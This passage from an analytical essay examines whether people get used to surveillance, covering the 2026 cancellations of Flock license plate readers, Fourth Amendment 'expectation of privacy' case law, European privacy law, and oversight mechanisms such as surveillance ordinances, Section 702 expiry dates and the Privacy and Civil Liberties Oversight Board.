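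San Diego's council changed its mind. Stephen Whitburn, Marni von Wilpert and Campillo voted for the plate readers at the 2025 review. Whitburn withdrew his support in October 2026, before the tracking case became public, and the other two withdrew theirs afterwards. The three were better informed than most residents, and they reversed their positions within about a year.

Resignation may partly explain why cancellations rose so quickly. Someone who disliked the cameras but thought complaining was useless might have reconsidered when a neighbouring town cancelled. Each cancellation would then make others more likely, and the number could rise from nine a month to 90 without a matching rise in dislike. But in August there were also arrests, protests at Flock's annual conference and a lot of news coverage, any of which could have created new opponents. To separate these explanations, a pollster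 would have had to ask the same residents before and after that summer whether they minded the cameras and whether they thought objecting would work.

Some people vandalised Flock cameras without waiting for a vote. ABC News cites reports of this in at least 36 states, where people sawed the cameras down or shot at them. This looks like a crude form of reactance. It also shows that some residents had barely habituated to the cameras, though a few vandals per state aren't evidence of how the average resident felt.

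### Why Flock was easier to cancel

Flock's size helped its opponents. If every town bought its cameras from a different local firm, people in California could learn very little about theirs from an arrest in Kentucky. Because the same company supplies both places, campaigners could point to the cameras on their own streets and say that this was the system in the news. They could also copy one another's arguments. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union called the opposition the most grassroots privacy backlash he had seen in more than 20 years.

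The contracts also ran out. Status quo bias normally protects an existing system, because removing it takes a decision. When a contract is about to expire, though, the council has to decide to keep the cameras, and if it can't agree, it loses them. San Diego's yearly review of surveillance technology has a similar effect, because the council must look at the readers again even if nobody complains.

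Local councils are also small, so a few members can change the outcome. When Whitburn, von Wilpert and Campillo changed sides, opponents had enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor then announced that he wouldn't use one. In Providence, however, the mayor's threatened veto could undo the council's ban.

Opposition also came from both parties. Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of the most Democratic cities in the country, ended its contract, and so did several Florida sheriffs after the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that a drive to a petrol station was "none of the government's damn business". National surveys have found that supporters of each party tend to mind surveillance less when their own president is in office. Searches for immigration enforcement under Donald Trump would therefore have upset Democrats most, but DeSantis objected to tracking ordinary drivers at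 all, an objection that doesn't depend on who is president, so people who disagreed about immigration could still vote for the same cancellation.

### What the cancellations left in place

The decisions that made the news differed a good deal in how much monitoring they removed.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | What remained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona | Shut off all 33 Flock readers | The city plans no replacement | Centers |
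| San Diego | Ended plate readers and smart streetlights | Dozens of other police surveillance technologies | NBC 7 San Diego |
| Florida | Barred all plate readers from state highways | Readers on local roads | Smalley |
| Texas | Barred state agencies from funding Flock cameras | Cameras that cities and counties pay for | Smalley |
| Los Angeles | Police declined to renew with Flock | A deal with the supplier Axon for plate readers in more than 1,600 patrol cars | MyNewsLA |

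After almost a year of campaigning against Flock in Fresno, California, the city council voted unanimously on 3 December to replace the company's cameras with 88 plate readers from Axon, as part of a $26.6 million agreement (Fresnoland, *Fresno council says 'yes' to automated license plate readers in new deal*, 2026). Opponents had raised the same concerns about Axon. They won one condition, that the police can't switch on the new cameras until the council has voted on rules for their use. Diaz (2026) reported for NPR, in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, that some other cities had also changed supplier and that privacy experts considered the alternatives no better. Flock was easier to cancel because opponents could blame a well-known company, but this also let officials respond to complaints about plate readers by changing supplier.

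The replacement deals may be harder to undo because they last longer and bundle plate readers with other products. Fresno's runs for five years, with an option for five more, and includes software that answers non-emergency calls to the police. The Los Angeles agreement is worth $235 million over ten years and includes body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. A council that later turns against plate readers will have fewer chances to let a contract expire, and will have to separate the readers from equipment it wants to keep. San Diego faced this second problem when it couldn't turn off its cameras without turning off its streetlights.

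In September, Los Angeles's police commissioners even approved a free three-month trial in which Axon and a subcontractor would clamp cameras to streetlights to collect more plate data. The subcontractor says its AI can also pick out pedestrians. The trial doesn't need the city council's approval, but in October two council members proposed that the council take up the Axon decisions, mainly so that the public could hear about the safeguards. Although cameras have multiplied in Los Angeles, the backlash has brought some safeguards there. The police say they have strengthened their rules on keeping and sharing data, and since July the commission has required public input and a vote before any new contract for plate readers.

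Officials who kept the readers often said that the devices solve crimes. Mike Karbassi, a Fresno council member who is helping to write the new rules, said the city had long used them against violent crime and that he didn't want to be responsible for what might follow if it stopped. Kenneth Gray, who teaches criminal justice at the University of New Haven, told ABC News that some unsolved cases might have been solved with a Flock camera nearby. This is a reasonable ground for endorsing the readers, so a council that keeps them isn't necessarily resigned or indifferent. But a list of solved cases doesn't show how many the police would have solved anyway. The wave of cancellations in 2026 has made a better test possible. Researchers could compare towns that cancelled with similar towns that didn't, and check whether the share of crimes solved drops in the first group.

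### Is surveillance a ratchet?

The Flock case does not fit well with the idea that surveillance can only expand. The political scientists David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz proposed a version of that idea, which they called a technological "ratchet effect", in a 2025 article in *Comparative Political Studies*. They argued that surveillance infrastructure can become difficult to dismantle once a government has built it, and that in countries that swing between more and less authoritarian rule, it can make a return to democracy harder.

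*We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* (Karpa, 2026) revisits an experiment from late 2022. Researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans as part of a study in five countries, and described an imaginary government platform that would combine face recognition, video and official databases to identify and prosecute people who "violate law and order". Some respondents also read that the platform could identify people who had taken part in an unauthorised political protest. About 41% of the Americans who read this version approved, the lowest share in any of the five countries.

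Approval was 33% among people aged 18 to 29 and 51% among those over 60. Karpa thinks younger people were more likely to see themselves as targets. Political views made little difference, with 43% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approving. He suggests that liberals may have pictured the rioters who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, while conservatives pictured Black Lives Matter marches. If so, people on both sides were approving of monitoring other people.

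Two in five of these respondents approved even though they learned about the most troubling use before they answered, whereas most people living with plate readers learned about theirs years afterwards. Revealing a new use, as happens with function creep, will therefore not turn everyone against a system. It will mostly move people who think the new use could affect them, which may be why stories about ordinary drivers and ex-girlfriends spread so widely. However, Karpa's post reports approval only for the version that mentioned protest, so it doesn't show how much the mention changed people's answers. Respondents also judged an imaginary system only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have got used to a real one.

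The cancellations count against a strong form of the ratchet, since Tempe went from 33 working readers to none in a day. They fit a weaker form better, because Los Angeles and Fresno dropped the supplier but kept reading plates, and a city that leaves the network can't recall what other agencies have already copied. Karpa makes a similar point about federal data, writing that immigration agents now use health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to decide where to carry out raids, and that nobody can take back what an agency has received. Cameras under a city contract are probably the easiest kind of monitoring infrastructure to remove.

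### The reforms after Snowden

The American government's own surveillance programmes are a harder case. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans in bulk. Opposition rose in the polls, as it did to Flock, because people learned about a use they hadn't been told about. Two years later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. The legal provision that the NSA relied on was due to expire on 1 June 2015 unless legislators acted, so they had a deadline for a decision, as officials do when a Flock contract is about to end.

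The outcome resembled Fresno's more than Tempe's. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain them with a court's approval. The agency gave up that narrower programme a few years later, after technical problems, when public interest had largely faded. Snowden also exposed a programme that collects foreigners' communications inside the United States and picks up some Americans' messages. The law that governs it also has an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024.

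An expiry date forces a vote but doesn't determine the result. In 2015, legislators could tell voters that the phone records programme had produced little, because an official review board had looked for a terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference and found none. They had no such finding about the foreign communications programme, which the same board judged valuable.

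## Whether legal privacy protection shrinks as expectations change

Courts could hold the operator of a monitoring system accountable long after the public has stopped objecting, because a single defendant can challenge the practice. That would count against the third premise of the worry about normalization, that accountability depends on continued opposition or attention. In the United States, though, the constitutional test for a search refers to what people expect, which is one reason Hartzog and colleagues worry about people getting used to monitoring.

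### The Katz test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Judges once took this to mean that only a physical intrusion on someone's property counted as a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had carried out a search when they recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth, even though they never entered it.

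Courts still use the test that Justice John Marshall Harlan set out in that case. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. If the police violate such an expectation, they have carried out a search and usually need a warrant. Otherwise the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, and they don't need a warrant or any particular reason.

The older rule survives alongside *Katz*. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this rule depends on physical intrusion, regardless of trespass law. Such a rule doesn't weaken when attitudes change, but it offers little protection against monitoring without physical intrusion, such as by a camera on a pole.

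### The circularity argument

Many judges and scholars have called the Katz test circular. Applied to monitoring, the argument runs:

1. The police carry out a search only if they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.
2. Society accepts an expectation as reasonable only if most people have it.
3. When a kind of monitoring becomes common, most people stop expecting privacy from it.

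Once a kind of monitoring is common, the police can use it without a warrant. A government could therefore expand its powers by introducing monitoring gradually and telling everyone about it.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court recognized that legal privacy protection could shrink if it depended only on what people expect. It imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would now enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court said judges should in that case ask what privacy people ought to have. But most monitoring spreads without such an announcement, so judges may not notice that it has changed what people expect.

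The second step is the weakest, because "expect" has two meanings. Suppose a woman predicts that the police will record her car with license plate readers, but thinks they have no business doing so. If the test concerns predictions, she has lost her protection, but if it concerns what people think they are entitled to, she keeps it unless her norms change too. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants to abandon the Katz test, wrote in 2026 that "nobody knows" which of these the test concerns.

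### "General public use"

The Court came close to writing the circularity argument into law in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search because the device was "not in general public use" and revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by entering.

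This criterion seems to imply that the police can use thermal imagers freely once enough people own them, though that doesn't strictly follow, because the Court said only what happens when a device is rare. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the criterion was perverse, since the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. But the Court also said in the majority opinion that it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, a standard that shouldn't change as more people buy cameras.

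But in an earlier case, *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), a common practice did reduce protection. Police had flown over a man's fenced yard and seen marijuana plants. The Court held that they needed no warrant, partly because flights overhead were routine.

### Do expectations follow the law?

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, surveyed Americans before and after *Riley v. California* to find out how easily privacy expectations change. In that case, decided unanimously on 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising, clear and widely reported, so it had a good chance of changing people's minds.

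Each survey used a new sample. Respondents imagined a person under arrest for cocaine possession or attempted murder, and considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading the list of recent calls. For each search, they rated whether the person would reasonably expect the police to do it, and said whether the police would need a warrant. They answered the same questions about eight physical searches that the ruling didn't affect, such as opening packages in the person's car.

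| Survey | People | Expected privacy in the phone (1–5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expected privacy rose by 0.21 points, equivalent to about one person in five moving up one point on the scale. The rise came entirely from the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling, and it had disappeared a year later. Expectations about physical searches didn't change significantly at any stage.

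Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that expectations are stable enough for judges to consult them through surveys. Their study is good evidence that a court ruling doesn't quickly change public expectations, but weaker evidence about monitoring. The Riley ruling increased privacy, and people might respond differently to losing it. People also heard about the ruling once, whereas they live with a camera network for years. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that they can't rule out a change over decades, in which people notice new police habits and come to regard them as normal. They add that if expectations do move that slowly, judges can still treat them as real.

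Some of Kugler and Strahilevitz's other results fit the circularity argument better. They also asked whether various kinds of police surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. From before the ruling to two years after it, the average fell from 2.67 to 2.47 for face recognition at a public sporting event, and from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on someone's laptop camera. They point out that Riley can't have caused these falls, since it pushed expectations the other way. The circularity argument predicts such falls if people were encountering more of these technologies, and the falls were about as large as the Riley effect and hadn't reversed by the last survey. But nobody measured what respondents had encountered, and answers about GPS tracking of cars and about phone location records hardly changed.

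Legal protection could shrink even if public opinion stays stable, because judges may wrongly believe that people no longer expect privacy. According to Kugler and Strahilevitz, when the Supreme Court relies on public expectations, the justices guess at them instead of using survey data. Donelson (2021) argues in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity* that the survey results don't settle the circularity worry, which was always about courts using improperly reduced expectations to deny protection. He suggests dropping the first part of the Katz test, the requirement that the person actually expected privacy. A court could then no longer deny protection to the woman who is resigned to plate readers on the grounds that she didn't expect privacy.

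### Phone location records

Legal privacy protection does not always shrink when monitoring becomes common. Phone location records are still protected, even though phone companies routinely log which mast each customer's phone connects to. They logged the location of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, about 100 times a day, and the police obtained his records without a warrant. The police had a strong precedent, because the Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they hand to a bank or a phone company.

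In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of a person's phone location records was a search. The Court said that people don't really choose to share their location, because phones are indispensable to modern life. It therefore treated the spread of phones as a reason for protection, contrary to the circularity argument that protection shrinks as monitoring becomes common. The Court also compared the records with what police could do before the digital age, when following someone for weeks was difficult and expensive. People had reasonably assumed that nobody was cataloguing their every movement, and the Court reasoned that a new technology shouldn't remove that expectation.

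The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police got a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres around that time. Google first sent anonymous records for 19 users. Officers looked more closely at nine, then obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, notes that most investigations start with a suspect, while such warrants work in reverse.

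On 29 June 2026 the Court held six to three that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and came from a company. Five justices relied on the Katz test. Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, since Chatrie could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it.

The government argued that users had chosen to share their location, since only about a third of Google account holders had turned tracking on. Its lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80% had. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to tie protection to the share of users who turn a feature on. Among other objections, it asked whether people would lose protection if a popular feature became less popular.

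The two decisions count heavily against the circularity argument for phone data, but Kyllo still leaves room for protection to shrink as a technology becomes common. In his Chatrie dissent, Justice Samuel Alito cited Kyllo when he listed a technology's prevalence among the things the Court has considered. The decisions may not protect drivers either. In 1983 the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy while driving on public roads, and in Chatrie it distinguished that case partly because people also carry phones into homes and doctors' offices. Plate readers don't track people inside those places. A dense network of them could still reveal a great deal about a driver's life, and in Jones five justices thought that long-term GPS tracking of a car violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court hasn't settled whether to treat such a network like the 1983 case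 or like long-term GPS tracking.

Chatrie also shows that a defendant may gain little from winning. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if it wasn't, the evidence may still be used, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. The trial judge had ruled that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data anyway.

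The ruling came ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant, and Google had received more than 11,000 in 2020 alone. By 2026, before the Court ruled, Google could no longer answer such warrants because it had moved location histories from its servers to users' phones in July 2025.

### The European approach

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, judges first ask whether the state has interfered with someone's private life. If it has, the state must show that the interference has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Courts applying European Union law use a similar test, and British judges have applied Article 8 to police face recognition.

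*S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) concerned a boy acquitted of attempted robbery and a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. The police had kept their fingerprints and DNA. The European Court of Human Rights held that storing a person's DNA profile interferes with private life even if no one uses it, and that keeping the fingerprints and DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely was disproportionate. The British government couldn't have won by showing that people had got used to the DNA database.

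The European Court still treats expectations of privacy as a significant but not conclusive factor in deciding whether monitoring in public affects private life at all. American and European courts differ more in what they do when expectations are low. An American court that finds no reasonable expectation of privacy stops there, whereas a European court can still examine how long the police keep the data and who may see it.

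Protection can shrink in Europe too, as a practice spreads from country to country. In *S. and Marper* the judges noted that no other country in the Council of Europe allowed DNA to be kept on such terms. If twenty countries had kept DNA from acquitted people, the British practice would have looked less extreme. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, though it found Britain's safeguards inadequate. Once judges accept a practice in principle, later cases tend to be about its safeguards. Safeguards protect people less than a ban would, but they give courts a reason to keep inspecting the practice after the public has lost interest.

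### Analysing data the police already have

AI makes the difference between the two approaches more important, because it can extract new information from old records. Suppose a town has kept a year of license plate records to find stolen cars. Without changing what its cameras record, it could buy software that flags drivers whose journeys resemble a drug courier's.

Under the Katz test, a flagged driver has to identify a search. The town could argue that it collected the records lawfully on public roads and that rereading them isn't a search. The driver could cite Chatrie, where the Court worried about officials picking whatever they want from an all-encompassing database. But the Court also said that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds, and the town could use that against the driver. If the original recording wasn't a search, it is hard to argue that software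 later turned it into one.

Public expectations would be a poor guide to legal protection from monitoring software, because few people have any expectations about software they have never heard of. If judges applied the Kyllo phrase "general public use" to software, the popularity of AI tools that recognise faces or places could weaken protection against the police, even though the police have far more data to run them on. Judges might well decline to extend the phrase, because it comes from a case about a home.

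European law makes it easier to treat the analysis as a separate interference. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their databases. It held that such analysis can add to the burden that the original collection placed on people's rights, because it can produce new knowledge about them. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for using the analysis. On that reasoning, the town would need a law permitting the courier software and specifying when the police may use it. The requirement of proportionality doesn't guarantee protection, though, because the town would find the software easier to justify if it caught many couriers.

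A driver also has to know about the software before she can challenge it. The people who brought the German case challenged the laws themselves and didn't have to prove that the police had analysed their data. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes allows similar complaints about secret surveillance. American courts are stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls abroad, because they couldn't show that it was.

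## What accountability requires once public attention has moved on

American courts usually examine a monitoring system only after someone who can show harm sues, and people rarely sue over something they have stopped noticing. If every way of holding operators to account worked like that, accountability would depend on continued opposition or attention, and premise 3 of the worry about normalization would be right. Four mechanisms might work without that attention: councils can make the police seek approval for new technology, legislators can give a power an expiry date, governments can set up permanent watchdogs, and operators can publish records of what they do. In the United States these mechanisms have uncovered misconduct while the public paid little attention, but often nothing was done about it until there was a deadline or a scandal.

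### What counts as accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct and may face consequences, and the forum can question and judge that conduct. For a town's licence plate readers, the actor would be the police department and the forum might be the town council.

On Bovens's definition, the police aren't fully accountable if they send the council a yearly report on their plate readers and nobody reads it. They have explained themselves, but nobody has questioned or judged them. They still aren't fully accountable if a councillor reads the report, asks why one officer searched for the same car 300 times, and concludes that he was stalking somebody, but the council can't discipline him, change the rules or cancel the contract. The council has then passed judgement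 without consequences.

The four devices supply different parts of this relationship.

| Device | Who can question the operator | What the operator must explain | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance ordinance | The city council | Why it wants a technology and how it has used it | The council refuses or cancels it |
| Expiry date | The legislature | Why it still needs the power | The power lapses |
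| US privacy board | Board members and their staff | Practices and records, including classified ones | Advice to Congress and the president |
| Published statistics | Anyone who reads them | How often it did something | Nothing directly |

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) described two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects agencies on a schedule, while in fire-alarm oversight it waits for complaints. Fire-alarm oversight takes less work for Congress because other people look for the problems, so a Congress that relies on it isn't necessarily neglecting its job.

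That works only if people do complain. For a monitoring system, a complaint depends on a chain of events:

1. Somebody misuses the system.
2. An outsider finds out.
3. She minds enough to want something done.
4. She thinks a complaint would help, so she makes one.
5. The complaint reaches a body that can act on it.

Secrecy breaks the chain at step 2. Habituation weakens step 3, and also step 2, because people who have stopped thinking about a system don't look into it. Resignation breaks it at step 4.

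Suppose officers run 10,000 searches a year and 200 are improper. If outsiders learn of a tenth of the improper searches, object to half of those, and complain about half of the ones they object to, the town gets five complaints a year. If people then grow used to the system, so that they object to only a quarter and complain about a quarter of those, it gets about one. If the police also become more secretive and outsiders learn of only 1% of the improper searches, the town gets one complaint every eight years. Officers are misusing the system as often as before, but the council would think things had improved.

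An inspector who checks 150 of the 10,000 searches at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one improper search, whatever the public knows or feels. She needs records that are complete and accurate enough to show that a search was improper. She also needs a salary and somebody who will act on her findings, and she may lose both if habituation or secrecy reduces public attention. Later research on Congress has found a great deal of routine oversight that no alarm had prompted, so legislators do sometimes pay for police patrols when nobody is complaining.

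### Councils that must approve police technology

Local councils used to approve monitoring technology with very little idea of what it was. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes how Seattle's council approved a police drone without realising what it was doing. Oakland created a centre that networked all its surveillance systems after a two-minute council review. In San Diego, elected representatives were only dimly aware that the police had built and deployed face recognition. Each city had a council that could have questioned these systems, but its members didn't ask about them.

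Surveillance ordinances are local laws meant to ensure that those questions get asked. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed 14 of them. All require yearly reports on how police use surveillance technology, and all but one let the council or another body approve or reject purchases. According to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, several ordinances also let people sue over violations, and three localities let courts exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules. Excluding evidence may be the more durable penalty, because a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to look for violations even if everyone else has lost interest.

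*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early assessment, was cautiously positive, finding that the laws appeared to give the public more insight into technologies that many residents didn't know their police were using. But the laws vary widely in how much they cover. The City of Portland compared seven jurisdictions while San Diego's ordinance was awaiting its final vote. Santa Clara County had introduced rules for more than 130 types of technology, while the other six averaged about ten each. San Francisco had identified more than 180 technologies, but its ordinance turned out never to have covered dozens of them.

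Santa Clara's total shows that a local government can get through the paperwork, but not how carefully anyone reviewed the policies. A board that spent 20 minutes on each of 130 policies would need about 43 hours, and most councils have many other duties.

In October 2025, the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) reported a version of this problem with the city's 2019 surveillance ordinance. It found that departments had made progress in complying, but that the law didn't let the city match the level of oversight to the risk of each use. If a low-risk sensor takes as much work to approve as a face recognition system, staff have less time for the face recognition system. The audit was an example of police-patrol oversight, and it found this fault six years after the law passed, when surveillance ordinances were no longer new.

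There are few systematic counts of how often councils refuse police requests, and they would be hard to interpret. If a council never refuses, it may be approving requests without scrutiny, or the police may have learned not to ask for what they won't get, or may have agreed to stricter rules before the vote. A better measure would be how often the police's proposed rules changed between the first draft and the final vote, and whether they became stricter.

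Exceptions weaken the ordinances too. Cities Today reports that San Diego exempted police officers on federal task forces from disclosing their use of surveillance technology. The argument for the exemption was that the officers would otherwise have to leave those task forces. Several groups opposed the exemption. In an emergency, police there can also use technology that the council hasn't approved, provided that they report it. San Francisco voters loosened their city's rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy for it.

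San Diego's plate readers are the best test of how an ordinance works as public attention changes, because the council reviewed them both when attention was low and when it was high. The ordinance gave the council the power to stop the readers and a date for deciding whether to do so. The council kept them at the first of these reviews and cancelled them only at the one that followed the tracking scandal. That may have been a reasonable response to new facts, but the police had been allowed to use the readers for internal investigations all along, and careful reviewers could have asked about this the year before.

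### Section 702 and its expiry dates

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorises the foreign communications programme that Edward Snowden exposed. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of targets and can search them for an American's name without a warrant.

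Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act in 2008 with an expiry date. It first renewed the law in December 2012, six months before Snowden's leaks, when few Americans had heard of the surveillance programme. The Senate rejected every proposed amendment, and Congress extended the law for five years. The deadline had made legislators vote while public attention was low, but they left the law's substance unchanged. In January 2018 Congress renewed it for six more years, with modest changes.

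By 2024 people inside the government knew much more about how the FBI used the data. The bureau had admitted to improperly searching it for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. In 2024 Congress renewed the law for only two years and added approval procedures for the FBI's searches. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives in a 212–212 tie.

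The FBI's searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, so Congress's vote can't have caused all of it. The FBI had been changing its procedures after criticism from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme in secret every year. The approaching deadline probably helped too, because the bureau wanted the law renewed and had reason to improve its practices before the vote.

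In 2026, by contrast, Congress missed the deadline and the law lapsed. It had been due to expire in April, but Congress had postponed the date to 12 June. A procedural vote then failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day. Apart from a brief gap in 2024, when the Senate missed its deadline, this was the first lapse since 2008.

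EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says another reason was that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the intelligence agencies' coordinating office. Both explanations are about distrust within Congress rather than anger among voters. A forum can evidently act without much public pressure if its members stop trusting the operator.

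The lapse didn't stop the monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire, and that companies must still comply with them. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An expiry date is a weaker check if the president can find another legal basis for the same surveillance.

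The deadline still changed which side needed a majority. Before June, critics needed one to restrict the programme, but now its supporters need one to bring it back, and they are trying to do so before the newly elected Congress takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, warned that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

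Supporters can also get around a majority by attaching the law to a bill that legislators feel they have to pass. Suppose 45 of 100 senators want the old law back unchanged, while 55 want a warrant requirement first. A separate bill to restore it would fail. If party leaders put the old law into the yearly defence bill, and 30 of the 55 critics vote for the defence bill anyway, it passes with 75 votes. Congress did something similar in December 2023, when it used the defence bill to extend Section 702 for four months. By 18 November 2026 negotiators hadn't settled whether to do it again, and more than 25 civil society groups had written to oppose the plan.

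An expiry date alone therefore guarantees that legislators will make a decision, but not that they will consider it carefully. Expiry dates have worked best when legislators had evidence of misuse at the time of the vote, which someone had to collect in the years between votes.

### A watchdog without a quorum

Part of that job fell to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body with five seats whose members come from both parties. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. Members can read classified material, so they can investigate programmes that are secret from the public. The board found no terrorism investigation in which the NSA's bulk phone records had made a concrete difference. In 2023 it also described the FBI's improper searches under Section 702.

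The board can't order an agency to stop anything. By Bovens's definition, it is a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement but can't directly impose consequences. Congress could impose them, and Section 702's expiry date gave it an occasion to do so. The board published its 2023 report a few months before a deadline, so legislators had its findings when they wrote the 2024 rules. The public had little to do with this. The episode is fair evidence against premise 3, although the board's majority had also wanted court approval for searches about Americans, and Congress didn't require it.

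In early 2025 President Trump removed two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair, also a Democrat, was already due to leave, so the board had one member left, Beth Williams, a Republican. It needs three for a quorum. The Record reported that without one, the board couldn't open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. If an agency had started using AI to search intercepted messages in the summer of 2025, the staff could have looked into it only as part of an older project.

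LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It later put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar case about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to a case summary by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025). The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when James, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), was urging the courts to side with the fired members.

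In the meantime, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board finished one major project, the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). It appeared in April, shortly before Congress was due to vote. The full board had approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the finished report. The report found that Section 702 was highly valuable and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. It also warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too seldom. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called this a notable emphasis for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the document "a BethCLOB report", after Beth Williams and the board's initials. The board replied that its professional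 staff had followed rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

The critics make a strong point about independence, but their factual case is weaker, because the Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court had both concluded in 2025 that the FBI's record was improving. A full board would have added disagreement. Its Democratic members might have asked why searches on political, media and religious figures had risen, or renewed the call for court approval, and legislators would have had to answer them.

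The board had the access to do its job in quiet periods, but it lost its independence because one official could remove its members. Few voters have heard of the board, so the removals probably did the president little political harm. Congress could deter removals by tying the agencies' powers to whether the board can function. For instance, the FBI might need a court's approval for every search about an American whenever the board lacks a quorum, which would give the president a reason to fill the seats quickly. But senators who dislike the programme could refuse to confirm anyone, so such a rule would need a deadline for voting on nominees. Britain would face the same design question with the watchdog it plans for police face recognition.

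### Published numbers and search logs

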